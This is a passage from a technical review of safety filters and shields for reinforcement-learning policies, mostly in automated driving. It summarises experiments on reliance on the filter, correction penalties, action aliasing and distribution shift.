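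A fuller experiment would use one filter throughout, such as RSS with one set of parameters and one fallback, and train policies on several objectives with that filter running. The simplest objective would reward only progress. Others would add passenger comfort, a bonus for staying in the lane centre or a courtesy term. The learning algorithm, the amount of training and the simulated traffic would stay the same. Each objective would need several training runs, since two runs with the same reward can produce policies that drive noticeably differently.

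Every policy would then face the same set of test situations, including queues beyond a junction, merges in dense traffic and ambulances approaching from behind. The researchers could not use the written rewards as the measure of success, because each policy would look good by its own. They could instead record:

- collisions and filter interventions
- hard braking by other drivers
- time spent stationary in a junction
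- trips that the car did not finish
- the delay to everyone else

Auditors could measure the delay an automated car causes by rerunning each situation with a typical human driver in its place. Rerunning it with no car in its place would be simpler, but would also count the delay that any car causes by being on the road.

If the filter is enough to make a bad objective safe in the wide sense, all these measures should be similar whatever the objective. If it prevents only collisions, collision counts should stay near zero for every policy while delays and hard braking differ. The test would need to be fairly large, because with 500 junction crossings per policy, a difference between 3% and 4% of crossings blocked would be hard to tell from chance. With 10,000 crossings per policy, that difference would be about four times its standard error.

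The researchers could then keep the best objective and change only the filter, for example by shortening its assumed response time from 1 second to 0.5. Any delay this removes came from the filter, not the objective. Without this comparison, they might change the reward to try to fix excessive stops that the car's fallback causes.

Simulating the other drivers would be the hardest part. Recorded traffic cannot be used to measure how much the automated car delays others, because a recorded car follows its original path whatever the automated car does. Simulated drivers do react, but a model that always brakes smoothly and in time would make a rude merge look harmless. People in a driving simulator could replace some of these models and report whether they felt cut off by a merge that left them enough room to stop.

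## Experiments with the filter removed: whether policies come to rely on it

A policy that drives acceptably behind a filter may have learned to avoid danger, or it may keep proposing dangerous actions that the filter blocks. The collision counts look the same in both cases while the filter runs. Researchers can tell which is true by switching the filter off after training. If the policy then behaves badly, it relies on the filter. The clearest tests involve a computer game and a small drone. In both, policies trained behind a filter did worse without it, by an amount that depended heavily on the training method.

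### Why a blocked action teaches the policy nothing

Suppose a car is approaching a queue of stopped cars, and its policy keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action. Early in training the estimates are close to guesses, say 6 points for holding speed and 5 for braking. Without a filter, the car tries holding its speed, hits the queue and loses 1,000 points, and the estimate for holding speed drops far below the one for braking. With a filter that masks forbidden actions, the car brakes because it has no other option. It never holds its speed here, so that estimate stays at 6. If someone later removes the filter, the policy picks the action with the higher estimate and drives into the queue.

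A neural network doesn't store a separate estimate for every situation, so what it learns elsewhere also affects its estimates for the queue. This can make the problem worse, because holding speed earns a good reward on an open road, where the filter permits it, and the network may apply the same high estimate in the queue.

A filter that projects actions leaves a similar gap. If it changes a proposed acceleration of +1 m/s² to −1, proposing +1 earns the same reward as proposing −1, so the reward does not favor the safe proposal. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not determine which of the two the policy learns to propose, because it assumes that the same filter runs in deployment.

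*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) reports a possible sign of this gap in agents that learn to predict their surroundings. The agents moved around a grid with some unsafe squares. An agent whose shield had kept it off those squares throughout training made worse predictions over ten steps than one that had sometimes entered them. One explanation the researchers offer is that the protected agent found unsafe states hard to represent because it had never experienced one.

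### Snake with and without a shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. Each snake moves through corridors and chooses a direction at every crossing. It can win by eating all the apples of its colour before the opponent eats all of its own, or by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield calculates the risk that each corridor leads to a collision within a set number of moves and blocks the corridors that are too risky.

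The researchers trained one kind of agent in four ways. One version had no shield, and another had a shield that only blocked actions. The other two had shields that also subtracted 100 points for each blocked action. One was strict and tolerated a collision risk of about 1%, while the other was permissive and tolerated about 50%. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games with no shield and another 1,000 with a strict one.

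| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---:|---:|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that only blocks | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with a penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with a penalty | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, the four policies were within 19 wins of each other, a difference that luck could explain. Without a shield, the agent that had trained behind the plain shield failed to win 302 games, more than twice as many as the agent that had trained unprotected. The penalties recovered some, but less than half, of this loss. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty falls on an action that might cause a collision several moves later, which may be harder to learn from than a penalty at the moment of the crash.

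A gap of 172 wins in 1,000 games is far too large to be luck in the games, but it could partly reflect luck in training, since the figures appear to come from one trained policy per method. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by averaging each combination of methods over ten random seeds, with 880 agents trained in all. Run time assurance is a component that monitors a policy's commands and modifies the unsafe ones, and an ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. The Snake results do have some support from a repetition in the original Snake paper, which used a different map and a more cautious reward. There too, the agent trained without a shield had fewer collisions when all the agents played unprotected.

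All the wins in the table came from an agent whose reward encouraged reckless play. It earned 100 points for winning by any means and only 10 for eating an apple, which encouraged it to get dangerously close to its opponent to cut it off. Könighofer and colleagues observed that all three policies trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples. The shields protected the agent from the risks of this strategy and may also have made it more attractive. A car trained with a collision filter could similarly learn to push in if its objective rewards doing so.

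### A drone that fails without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found much stronger reliance on the filter. Their simulated quadrotor drone had to follow a point moving along a figure of eight for five seconds. At each of 250 steps it received a reward of exp(−2d²), where d is its distance from the point in metres, so a perfect flight would score 250. The filter limited the drone's position, speed and tilt.

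The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the point perfectly would break the position limits. The reward therefore encouraged some flying that the filter did not allow, much as a reward for speed encourages driving that breaks the RSS limits.

At each step, the filter looked 0.4 seconds ahead and made the smallest change to the drone's command that would keep a safe path available. During training, the researchers also subtracted a correction penalty that grew with the size of this change:

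$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{applied}} \rVert^2 .$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $u_{\text{proposed}}$ the policy's command, $u_{\text{applied}}$ the command after filtering, and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with no filter. They did five training runs for each method and tested the resulting policies from 100 starting points. The scores below leave out the penalties.

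| How the policy trained | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A drone that stayed about 28 centimetres from the moving point throughout would score 212.6, and one that stayed about 1.25 metres away would score 11.2. Under the weakest penalty, the policy flew well with the filter on but could hardly perform the task without it.

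Raising the weight to 10 removed this difference on average, but not in every flight. The standard deviation of the scores was 14 points with the filter and 50 without it, so some of the unfiltered flights must have gone badly. Heavier penalties led to fewer violations, but every method produced policies that broke the limits once the filter was off, even when the average score stayed the same.

Heavy penalties also reduced performance. The policy with weight 100 hardly relied on the filter, but with the filter on it scored 5% less than the policy with weight 1. A developer choosing a weight has to decide how much performance to give up in normal use for better behaviour if the filter stops working.

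The researchers also flew a real drone, five times with each of five controllers. A perfect flight would have scored 375. With the filter on, a policy trained without it scored 263.5, and the best policy trained with it scored 316.1. With a penalty weight of 10, the score fell to 305.5, so a heavier penalty lowered the score on the real drone as well as in simulation. There are no scores from real flights without the filter, so the evidence that policies come to rely on it comes only from simulation.

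A smaller result in *Learning When to Act* (2026) points the same way. Its policies learned to control three simulated systems, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, while sending commands as rarely as possible. With the safety override and its penalty disabled, the systems needed commands more often, and two of the three were also much less stable. Because the comparison removes the override and the penalty together, it does not show how much each contributed.

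### Adding a filter that the policy has never met

The drone results also show that adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowered the score, from 222.1 to 200.2, or about 10%. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the filter forbade part of the path that the reward favoured. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214.1, which suggests that about 8 of the 22 points lost came from obeying the limits. The other 14 were lost because the policy had not learned to fly with a filter. This split is rough, since the scores varied by about 14 to 17 points within each method.

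In Snake, how well an agent adapted to a shield added after training depended on its learning algorithm. The agents in the table used neural networks, and the one trained without a shield adapted easily, winning 913 games once it had one. A simpler agent, which based its estimates only on the distance to the next apple, adapted much less well. Over 100 games with the shield, the version trained without it won 54, compared with 96 for the version trained with it.

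A developer who trains without the filter therefore keeps the policy from relying on it, but risks a loss of performance when the filter is added. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general reason for this loss, which is that a shield added at deployment may force the system into behaviour that is safe but far from the best available.

### Fading the shield out

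Reliance can be temporary if the policy keeps learning while the filter is gradually removed. Carr and colleagues tested this in six grid worlds, where agents had to reach goals while avoiding traps or moving robots. The agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks over 5,000 episodes, counting at most one violation per episode.

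| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Fading out the shield removed almost all of the reliance. Even after the sudden switch-off, agents committed half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield. In Snake, by contrast, the shielded agents did worse than the unshielded one. The most likely reason for the difference is that Carr and colleagues let their agents continue training after the switch-off, while the Snake agents went straight from shielded training to an unshielded test. The grid tasks were also hard to learn without help, because rewards were rare and agents often hit a hazard before reaching a reward.

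For a car, the 27 violations during fading would be collisions or other dangerous failures, so developers would have to fade the shield in a simulator. Carr and colleagues recommend fading mainly for overcautious shields, where entering a forbidden state is "unfortunate but not safety-critical". It could suit a rule about lane position better than one about pedestrians.

Fading also depends on the objective penalizing danger correctly. As the shield disappears, the agent learns to avoid hazards because the reward penalizes reaching them. In one of the grid worlds, being caught by a robot loses the agent 1,000 points, as many as it gains by reaching the goal. If a car were trained on one of the published rewards that score a crash above staying parked, it could learn that crashing is acceptable as its filter faded.

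He and colleagues do the opposite and phase the shield in during training. Their shield learns what is dangerous from experience, so at first it often blocks the wrong actions. In the grid world they left it off for the first ten episodes, then used it in every third episode, then in every second, and kept it on after episode 30. During the first 100 episodes, agents trained this way earned more reward than agents whose learned shield was on from the start. The schedule also lets a policy experience some bad outcomes before the shield blocks them, which might make the policy rely on the shield less. But they kept the shield on in their tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the schedule reduces reliance.

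### A limit on the risk without the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method for training policies that will eventually run without a backup. During training, a backup policy takes over whenever a proposed action would be riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a set threshold. The learning algorithm treats each takeover as the end of the episode and penalizes the policy. The policy gets no reward for what the backup does next, so it can't benefit from being rescued.

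Let $F(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ ends in failure when it runs alone, with later failures counting for less, and let $F_{\text{filter}}(\pi)$ be the same probability with the interventions running. If $c$ is the penalty for an intervention, and the policy's score in training is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then Wagener and colleagues prove that

$$F(\pi) \le F_{\text{filter}}(\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{c}.$$

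Some policy never triggers an intervention, and a policy that does trigger one loses at least $c$ points compared with choosing a permitted action instead. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best therefore triggers interventions with a probability of at most about $\varepsilon/c$. Removing the filter changes nothing until it would have intervened, so removing it adds at most about $\varepsilon/c$ to the risk.

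This bound is only useful if learning is very accurate. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, so the total reward can reach 100. A policy that comes within 1% of that maximum has $\varepsilon = 1$. With a penalty of 1 point, the bound then allows removing the filter to raise the probability of failure by as much as 1, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the added risk below one in a thousand, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.001, a hundred-thousandth of the maximum reward. A larger penalty tightens the bound but also makes the rewards more variable and learning harder. This should be less of a problem than with the crash penalties discussed earlier, because interventions are much more common than crashes.

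The proof also requires that every situation offers at least one action that does not trigger an intervention. In one experiment, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed while one part of its body had to stay within a range of heights. A simple rule that checked the predicted height after each action kept the robot within the limits throughout training, but the robot was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues think that under this rule, every action probably triggered an intervention in some situations. If so, the policy could not learn to avoid interventions there. Policies trained with rules that checked several steps ahead remained safe after the rules were removed.

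A developer who saw only the robot's perfect training record could easily have concluded that it no longer needed protection.

### Does reliance matter if the filter always runs?

Many researchers think it does not matter if a policy comes to rely on its filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may become dependent, but say this is no problem if the filter also runs during deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a touchdown game, says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Its policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

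Policies trained without a filter are not safe on their own either. Drone policies trained this way also broke the limits when they flew without a filter, and even the best unshielded Snake agent won more games once it had a shield. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a system needs its shield in use however it was trained. A developer who worries about reliance therefore can't solve the problem just by training without the filter.

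*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), by contrast, says that the shield "may be discarded" once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it as a monitor where the policy has no safety guarantee. Discarding the shield is reasonable only if the policy's own proposals are safe. As the projection example shows, a policy can be optimal with a filter in place and still propose accelerating into a queue.

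The case for worrying about reliance is that no filter works perfectly all the time. Suppose that every dangerous proposal that the filter misses leads to a crash. Then

$$\text{crashes per km} = \text{dangerous proposals per km} \times \text{share that the filter misses}.$$

A policy that relies on the filter proposes dangerous actions more often, which gives the filter more chances to fail. If the filter misses one in 10,000 of these proposals, a policy that makes a dangerous proposal every 1,000 km will crash about once in ten million kilometres, while a policy that makes one every kilometre will crash about once in 10,000 km. Both would probably complete a short test without crashing.

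A filter can miss a dangerous action because its sensors overlook a pedestrian or because its rules don't cover the event, as in the simulated crash that RSS did not predict. It may also be too slow. Könighofer and colleagues warn that their shield has no upper limit on its computing time, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait for an answer. A snake in a long corridor can wait, but a car at 20 m/s travels ten metres in half a second.

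A developer may also relax the filter deliberately, for example by choosing looser RSS parameters. A policy that had learned to keep a comfortable distance might hardly change its driving, but one that had always proposed driving closer than the filter allowed would immediately drive closer, even if passengers disliked it.

A policy can rely on the filter only for dangers that the filter blocks, and this reliance makes a bad objective more harmful when the filter fails. Harms that the filter never blocked, such as stopping in junctions, are the same with the filter on or off.

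### Do correction penalties repair the objective?

When the reward measures only progress, the policy isn't penalised for proposing to accelerate towards a queue, since the filter will brake anyway. A correction penalty lowers the reward for such proposals, which gives the policy an incentive to brake by itself. In this way, the penalty builds some of the filter's constraints into the objective.

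In theory, the penalty needn't make the driving worse. If any policy behind a perfect filter instead proposed the actions that the filter would have applied, the car would drive exactly as before, but the filter would have nothing to correct and the penalty would disappear. The best possible driving is therefore the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only makes a safe proposal score higher than an unsafe one that leads to the same action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument, but add that in practice the penalty's weight affects how the policy behaves and that nothing guarantees safe proposals.

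The theory assumes that the policy can work out what the filter will do. Take the earlier turn across oncoming traffic, worth 10 points with a 20% chance of success, but drop the penalty for hard braking. Suppose that the filter has a radar that detects approaching cars before the policy can, and that in a failed attempt it changes a proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² into braking at −4. The correction is 6 m/s², so the penalty is 36α. An attempt then earns an average of

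$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 36\alpha = 2 - 28.8\alpha .$$

Without a correction penalty, the car gains 2 points on average by trying. Once α exceeds about 0.07, trying loses more points than it gains, and the car waits forever, as it did with the braking penalty. The filter would have prevented a collision in either case.

Random exploration can have a similar but milder effect. A policy that tries slightly different actions during training will sometimes cross the filter's limit by accident and be penalized, which it can avoid by staying well inside the limit. This may be one reason the drone scored lower with the heaviest penalty. Extra distance from the limit would often be good for a car, but filters also block harmless actions, and a heavily penalized policy learns to avoid those too.

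The size of a correction is also a poor measure of harm. Changing an acceleration of +1 m/s² to −1 m/s² incurs a penalty of 4α whether the car was about to hit a child or come slightly too close to a parked van. A developer could weight corrections by the likely severity of the crash, but would then have to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of crash, which is part of writing the objective.

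A correction penalty can teach a policy only about what the filter already checks. In Snake, the agent learned something about collisions from the penalising shields, but it still concentrated on cutting off its opponent. A car trained with a correction penalty may likewise learn to keep its distance without being corrected, while still blocking junctions and pushing in wherever the gap is legal. The penalty repairs the objective's treatment of collisions, and a penalty that is too heavy adds a new error by making the car timid.

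### From games and drones to cars

Any policy that learns by trial and error, whatever the vehicle, will learn little about an outcome that never happens, so there is good reason to expect a car trained with the filter to rely on it somewhat. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be.

The drone experiment probably exaggerates how much a driving policy would come to rely on the filter. A quadrotor needs constant control to stay in the air, and without the filter a few bad commands can send it far off its path. A car on a quiet road can go a long way before it needs an intervention. A driving policy first trained to imitate people would also have learned from examples of them braking for queues without a filter, so it might rely on one less.

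Snake is closer to traffic in one respect, because another player reacts and gets in the way. But the opponent is trying to win, the agent decides only at crossings, and a collision merely ends the game. Neither experiment includes pedestrians, poor visibility or rules that people interpret differently.

Published driving experiments that remove the filter after training are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which describes a policy trained to control a car as it drifted, or slid sideways, through a bend. The policy chose how sharply the path should curve, and the filter adjusted this choice. Early in training, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes were cut short. Later, the policy's choices became smoother and the filter corrected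 them less.

This is encouraging, since we would not expect a policy that relied completely on its filter to need fewer corrections. But a low rate of intervention is not evidence that the car would be safe without the filter. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and the filter changes one in a thousand, or one every 100 seconds. If one in a hundred of those changes prevents a crash, the car without its filter would crash about once every 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, of driving.

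Developers could safely measure in a simulator how often the filter is the only thing preventing a collision. For each intervention in a car's test drives, they could restart the scene just before it with the filter off and record whether the policy recovers or crashes.

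## Experiments with the filter added or changed: distribution shift

Adding a filter to a policy that trained without one can also cause problems. Each intervention puts the car in a situation that the policy's own choice would not have led to, and the policy has to continue driving from there. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the situations in use differ from those in training.

Three distribution shifts matter for filtered cars. If a policy trained without the filter, the filter's interventions can put the car at speeds and in positions that the policy rarely encountered in training. A policy trained with the filter adapts to these, but when the filter replaces its proposed action, it may attribute the result to the action it proposed. After training, the road, the traffic or the filter may change.

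### An aborted merge

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and has to move into the next lane, where another car is 50 metres behind at the same speed. In training, without a filter, the policy usually completed merges like this. The developers have since added a filter with the simplified merging rule and the cautious RSS values from the earlier examples. The filter requires 56.5 metres to the car behind, so it rejects the merge, brakes at 4 m/s² for one second and returns control to the policy.

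The car is now doing 16 m/s beside traffic doing 20 m/s. The policy has rarely encountered this situation because nothing interrupted its merges in training. If it chooses actions based only on the current state, it has no record of the refusal, so it may well propose the same merge again. By now the other car is closer and would need more room to stop behind a slower vehicle.

| Moment | Car's speed | Distance to the car behind | Distance the filter requires |
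|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First attempt | 20 m/s | 50 m | 56.5 m |
| After one second of braking | 16 m/s | 48 m | 65.5 m |
| After two seconds of braking | 12 m/s | 42 m | 72.5 m |

The shortfall grows from 6.5 metres to 30.5 metres. If the car had accelerated at 2 m/s² instead, with a clear road ahead, the filter would have permitted the merge after just over a second.

The policy may also regain speed between attempts, since the filter lets it accelerate in its own lane. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for two seconds restores the speed lost by braking at 4 m/s² for one second. A policy that tries again whenever it returns to 20 m/s will trigger the brakes about every three seconds, and each cycle brings the car in the next lane six metres closer. Engineers call this rapid switching between two controllers chattering. The car breaks no distance rule, but it jolts its passengers and confuses the driver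 behind.

A filter can prevent chattering by keeping control for longer. It might block any new merge for ten seconds, or until the gap is five metres longer than required. The ride would be smoother, but the delay could make a car on a slip road run out of road.

### Evidence of chattering

Earlier sections mentioned filters that oscillated or switched on and off within one drive, but direct measurements of this chattering in driving are hard to find. The usual measure is the intervention rate, the share of steps at which the filter changes the action, which doesn't distinguish one long intervention from many short ones. If a filter changes 100 steps out of 1,000, at ten steps a second, the car may have braked once for ten seconds or 100 times for a tenth of a second. Developers would need to count separate interventions as well.

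The best related evidence comes from a benchmark that Krasowski and colleagues ran alongside their survey. They tested filters on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a drone in place, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. When the filter projected an unsafe action onto the nearest permitted one, it often left the system with few permitted actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly reduce the permitted actions to very few. In the aborted merge, too, each refusal makes the next one more likely.

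The intervention rates fit this account. On the drone task, the policy trained with SAC needed corrections at 52% of steps when the filter used projection, but at only 5% when it replaced each unsafe action with a random permitted one. The other four algorithms showed the same ordering, though some had smaller gaps. A random permitted action usually lies well inside the limits, whereas a projected action lies exactly on them.

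A filter could replace a rejected action with one that deliberately moves the car away from danger, rather than with a random manoeuvre, which nobody would want in traffic. The survey cites Fisac and colleagues, who argue that this performs better than projection in uncertain real environments. In traffic, however, moving away from one danger can mean moving towards another. If the merging car brakes hard to avoid something in front, it gets closer to the driver behind.

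### Learning from an action the car did not take

Training with the filter exposes the policy to what happens after an intervention, but the learning algorithm then needs a rule for which action to credit. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s², the filter changes it to −1 m/s², and the car earns 3 points. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways of recording this. The table assumes a 2-point penalty for a correction.

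| What the algorithm records | Entry in the training data |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | +1 earned 3 points |
| The proposed action with a penalty | +1 earned 1 point |
| The executed action | −1 earned 3 points |
| Both | +1 earned 1 point, and −1 earned 3 points |

The first entry records the result of braking as the result of accelerating. This prediction is correct while the same filter is running, because proposing +1 leads to braking and 3 points. Oh and colleagues' theorem relies on treating the filter as part of the car's surroundings in this way. The entry becomes false if someone changes the filter to let the acceleration through.

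Recording the executed action describes the physics correctly, but it can interfere with learning. PPO, for example, assumes that its data come from the current version of the policy, but here the executed action came from the filter. On the drone task with continuous actions and random replacement, PPO policies trained on executed actions needed corrections at 86% of steps. Policies trained on their own proposed actions needed corrections at 23% of steps, or 10% when a penalty was added.

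The next table gives PPO's results on the drone task when the algorithm recorded proposed actions. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. "Continuous" means the policy could choose any value within a range, and "discrete" means it chose from a fixed list.

| Method | Return, continuous | Actions changed | Return, discrete | Actions changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random replacement | −0.39 | 23% | −0.13 | 2% |
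| Random replacement with a penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.11 | 0% |
| Projection | −0.31 | 47% | −0.34 | 46% |
| Projection with a penalty | −0.33 | 44% | −0.24 | 2% |
| Masking | −0.43 | – | −0.25 | – |
| No filter | −0.86 | – | −0.11 | – |

The table has no rates for masking because a masked policy cannot propose a forbidden action. The benchmark instead reports how large the permitted set was. Masking did badly with continuous actions partly because the benchmark's version can only represent permitted sets that are box-shaped and centred on the middle of the full range, so it may also rule out many harmless actions.

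All the filtered policies stayed within the safety limits. Without a filter, the continuous version had a violation rate of 94%, while the discrete version had no violations after training and matched the best return among the filtered policies. So the filter prevented violations during learning but did not always improve the final policy.

Averaged over all five algorithms, penalising corrections gave the highest returns and the lowest intervention rates under both replacement and projection. In the table, however, the penalty made no difference for projection with continuous actions. Many of the other differences are uncertain because returns within a method typically varied by about 0.1. A simple constant penalty was enough in these tasks, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need careful tuning and that a policy could exploit the penalty too.

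### Action aliasing

Filtered training has a further difficulty when many different proposals lead to the same executed action, which researchers call action aliasing. With replacement, the reward that the policy experiences is

$$r_\varphi(s,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if the filter permits } a,\\ r_{\text{rep}}(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{rep}}(s)$ is the average reward of whatever the filter substitutes. The second line does not contain $a$, so all forbidden proposals score the same on average. Projection has this effect when the policy controls only acceleration, because every proposal above the limit ends up at the limit. If the policy also steers, some information survives, since proposals with different steering angles can end up at different points on the edge.

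Aliasing can keep a policy at the edge of the envelope even when the written objective favours staying away from it. Suppose the filter permits accelerations of −1 m/s² or lower, and the reward is 5 points for −1 and 6 points for −2 because the developer included a term for keeping a comfortable distance. A policy that proposes +2 gets 5 points because the filter changes the action to −1. Many algorithms improve a policy by trying small variations, but +1.8 and +2.2 also get 5 points, so these trials don't show that braking harder would earn more points.

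A penalty that grows with the size of the correction provides this sign. If the penalty is half a point per m/s² of correction, proposing +2 scores 3.5, +1 scores 4, 0 scores 4.5 and −1 scores 5. The policy can then improve step by step until it reaches −2. A constant penalty would give +2, +1 and 0 the same score, so it helps only if the policy's random variations sometimes reach the permitted actions.

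A car that always follows at the legal minimum distance might have an objective that rewards this, or its training might have stalled at the limit. These causes need different remedies. Strengthening the reward's comfort term will achieve little if the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter turns into the same one.

Krasowski and colleagues also point out that projection makes a policy try actions on the edge of the safe set far more often than actions inside it. Recording the executed action improved the results under projection but made them worse under replacement. They suggest this is because replacement changes the action more, so the policy was less likely to have chosen the recorded action itself.

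### The drifting car

The driving study closest to these questions is the drifting-car simulation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*. The policy trained with the filter from the start, for up to 3,000 episodes of 18 seconds. The algorithm recorded the policy's own proposals. The reward penalised straying from the path, pointing in the wrong direction and proposing actions that the car's low-level controller could not carry out, but it did not penalise the filter's corrections.

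A correction penalty could not have caused the decline in the filter's corrections described in the previous section, so the ordinary reward was apparently enough to make the policy's proposals safer. Aliasing was also limited, because the filter penalised both distance from the proposal and abrupt changes in the curve over its planning horizon. The study illustrates the shrinking corrections with three episodes and gives no intervention rate for the whole of training.

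The trained car's average distance from the path was 26% smaller with the filter than without it, and its average error in direction was 42% smaller. The filter was supposed to keep the car within 1.5 metres of the path, but some early episodes ended because the car was more than 5 metres away. One possible reason is that the filter's model treated the car's speed and rate of turning as constant in its predictions. Another is that the policy also supplied an estimate of the road's grip, which the filter did not check.

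The researchers then tested the trained car on three bends that were not in its training. Its typical error rose from 0.13 metres to between 0.26 and 0.39. The error of a conventional planner without learning rose from 0.36 metres to between 0.37 and 0.53, so the learned policy remained better but lost more of its accuracy. The researchers did not test the car without the filter on the new bends, so the results do not show how much the filter helped there.

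The study suggests that one could save computing time by omitting the filter after enough training, but does not test this. On an empty bend, following the path is close to what anyone would want from the car. A policy that needs fewer corrections there has become better at drifting, but this is little evidence of how it would treat other drivers.

### When the task changes after training

A filter can protect a policy in situations the policy's training did not cover, if the filter's own model still applies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives an example. A cart had to move to the right while balancing a pole that could lean at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. The policy trained on runs of 200 steps and then had to control the cart in runs of 1,000 steps.

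The shield worked much like the rollout-based filter in the Safety Gymnasium tests. It allowed an action only if a backup policy could then safely bring the cart to a state in which it could balance the pole indefinitely, and do so within 100 steps. This check covers only the current state, so it needs far less computation than proving in advance that the policy is safe everywhere.

In the 200-step runs, the policy was 100% safe with or without the shield, which lowered its reward somewhat. In the 1,000-step runs, the shielded policy was still 100% safe, but the unshielded policy's safety probability was essentially zero. Bastani defines this probability as the share of visited states that are safe. By that definition, the unshielded policy should have scored at least 20%, because its first 200 steps were safe in the shorter runs. His figure may instead be the share of runs that were safe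 throughout. Under either definition, the 200-step runs did not reveal the failure.

The policy had learned a way of moving the cart that worked for 200 steps and failed later. A driving policy trained only on short scenes could have a similar fault. For example, it might creep toward the car ahead so slowly that each scene ends before they crash. A filter that checks the distance at every step would catch this.

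Looking further ahead also made the shield less restrictive. Without the part of the backup that recovers from a lean, the shield could approve only actions that kept the pole almost upright, and the cart hardly moved. This version was equally safe but earned the lowest reward. For a self-driving car, Bastani suggests that the recovery could be slamming on the brakes. His method returns control to the learned policy as soon as the check passes, so the car need not stop completely. This reduces delay but also allows the policy to propose the rejected action again, as in the aborted merge.

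This experiment changed only the length of the run. The physics stayed the same, and the shield had an exact model of them. The method also assumes accurate perception, and Bastani leaves systems with several robots to later work. On a road, the filter would have to predict what other drivers do as well.

### When the road changes after training

As in the earlier wet-road example, a filter approves gaps that are too short if the car cannot brake as hard as the filter assumes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shield that revises its predictions as conditions change. It finds the combination of learned patterns that best fits recent movements. The policy receives the same information, so the shield and policy can both adapt without retraining.

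The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each and subtracts a margin for its own recent errors:

$$\text{score}(a)=\nu(\hat{s}_{t+1})-2L\,\Gamma_t .$$

Here $\nu$ measures how safe the predicted next situation is, for instance by the distance to the nearest obstacle. $\Gamma_t$ estimates how wrong the prediction might be, and $L$ is how strongly such an error could affect $\nu$. With a predicted distance of 1 metre, an estimated error of 0.2 metres and $L=1$, the score is 0.6 and the action passes. If a slippery surface makes the predictions worse and the estimated error grows to 0.6 metres, the score is −0.2 and the shield rejects the same action. When no sampled action passes, the shield takes the one with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

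Kwon and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, one of them a small car, in four tasks with obstacles or boundaries. During training they varied gravity, friction, mass and two other properties between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested with values outside this range (0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5) and more obstacles. The adaptive shield, combined with a training method that discouraged risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six rival methods, even though the rivals received the true values of the hidden properties. The shield alone also did well, but less consistently.

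The shield ran its full check on about 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. The check starts whenever the robot comes close to a hazard, whether or not the proposed action is dangerous, so these figures are not intervention rates. Runs took 5% to 45% longer to compute on average.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than that of a shield with an exact model. If the error estimate fails with probability $\delta$, the long-run rate of violations is at most $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. The experiments set $\delta$ to 2%. Even if $\bar\epsilon$ were zero, a car making ten decisions a second could average one violation every five seconds and still meet this bound. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" in such guarantees when conditions go beyond the data behind the shield's predictions.

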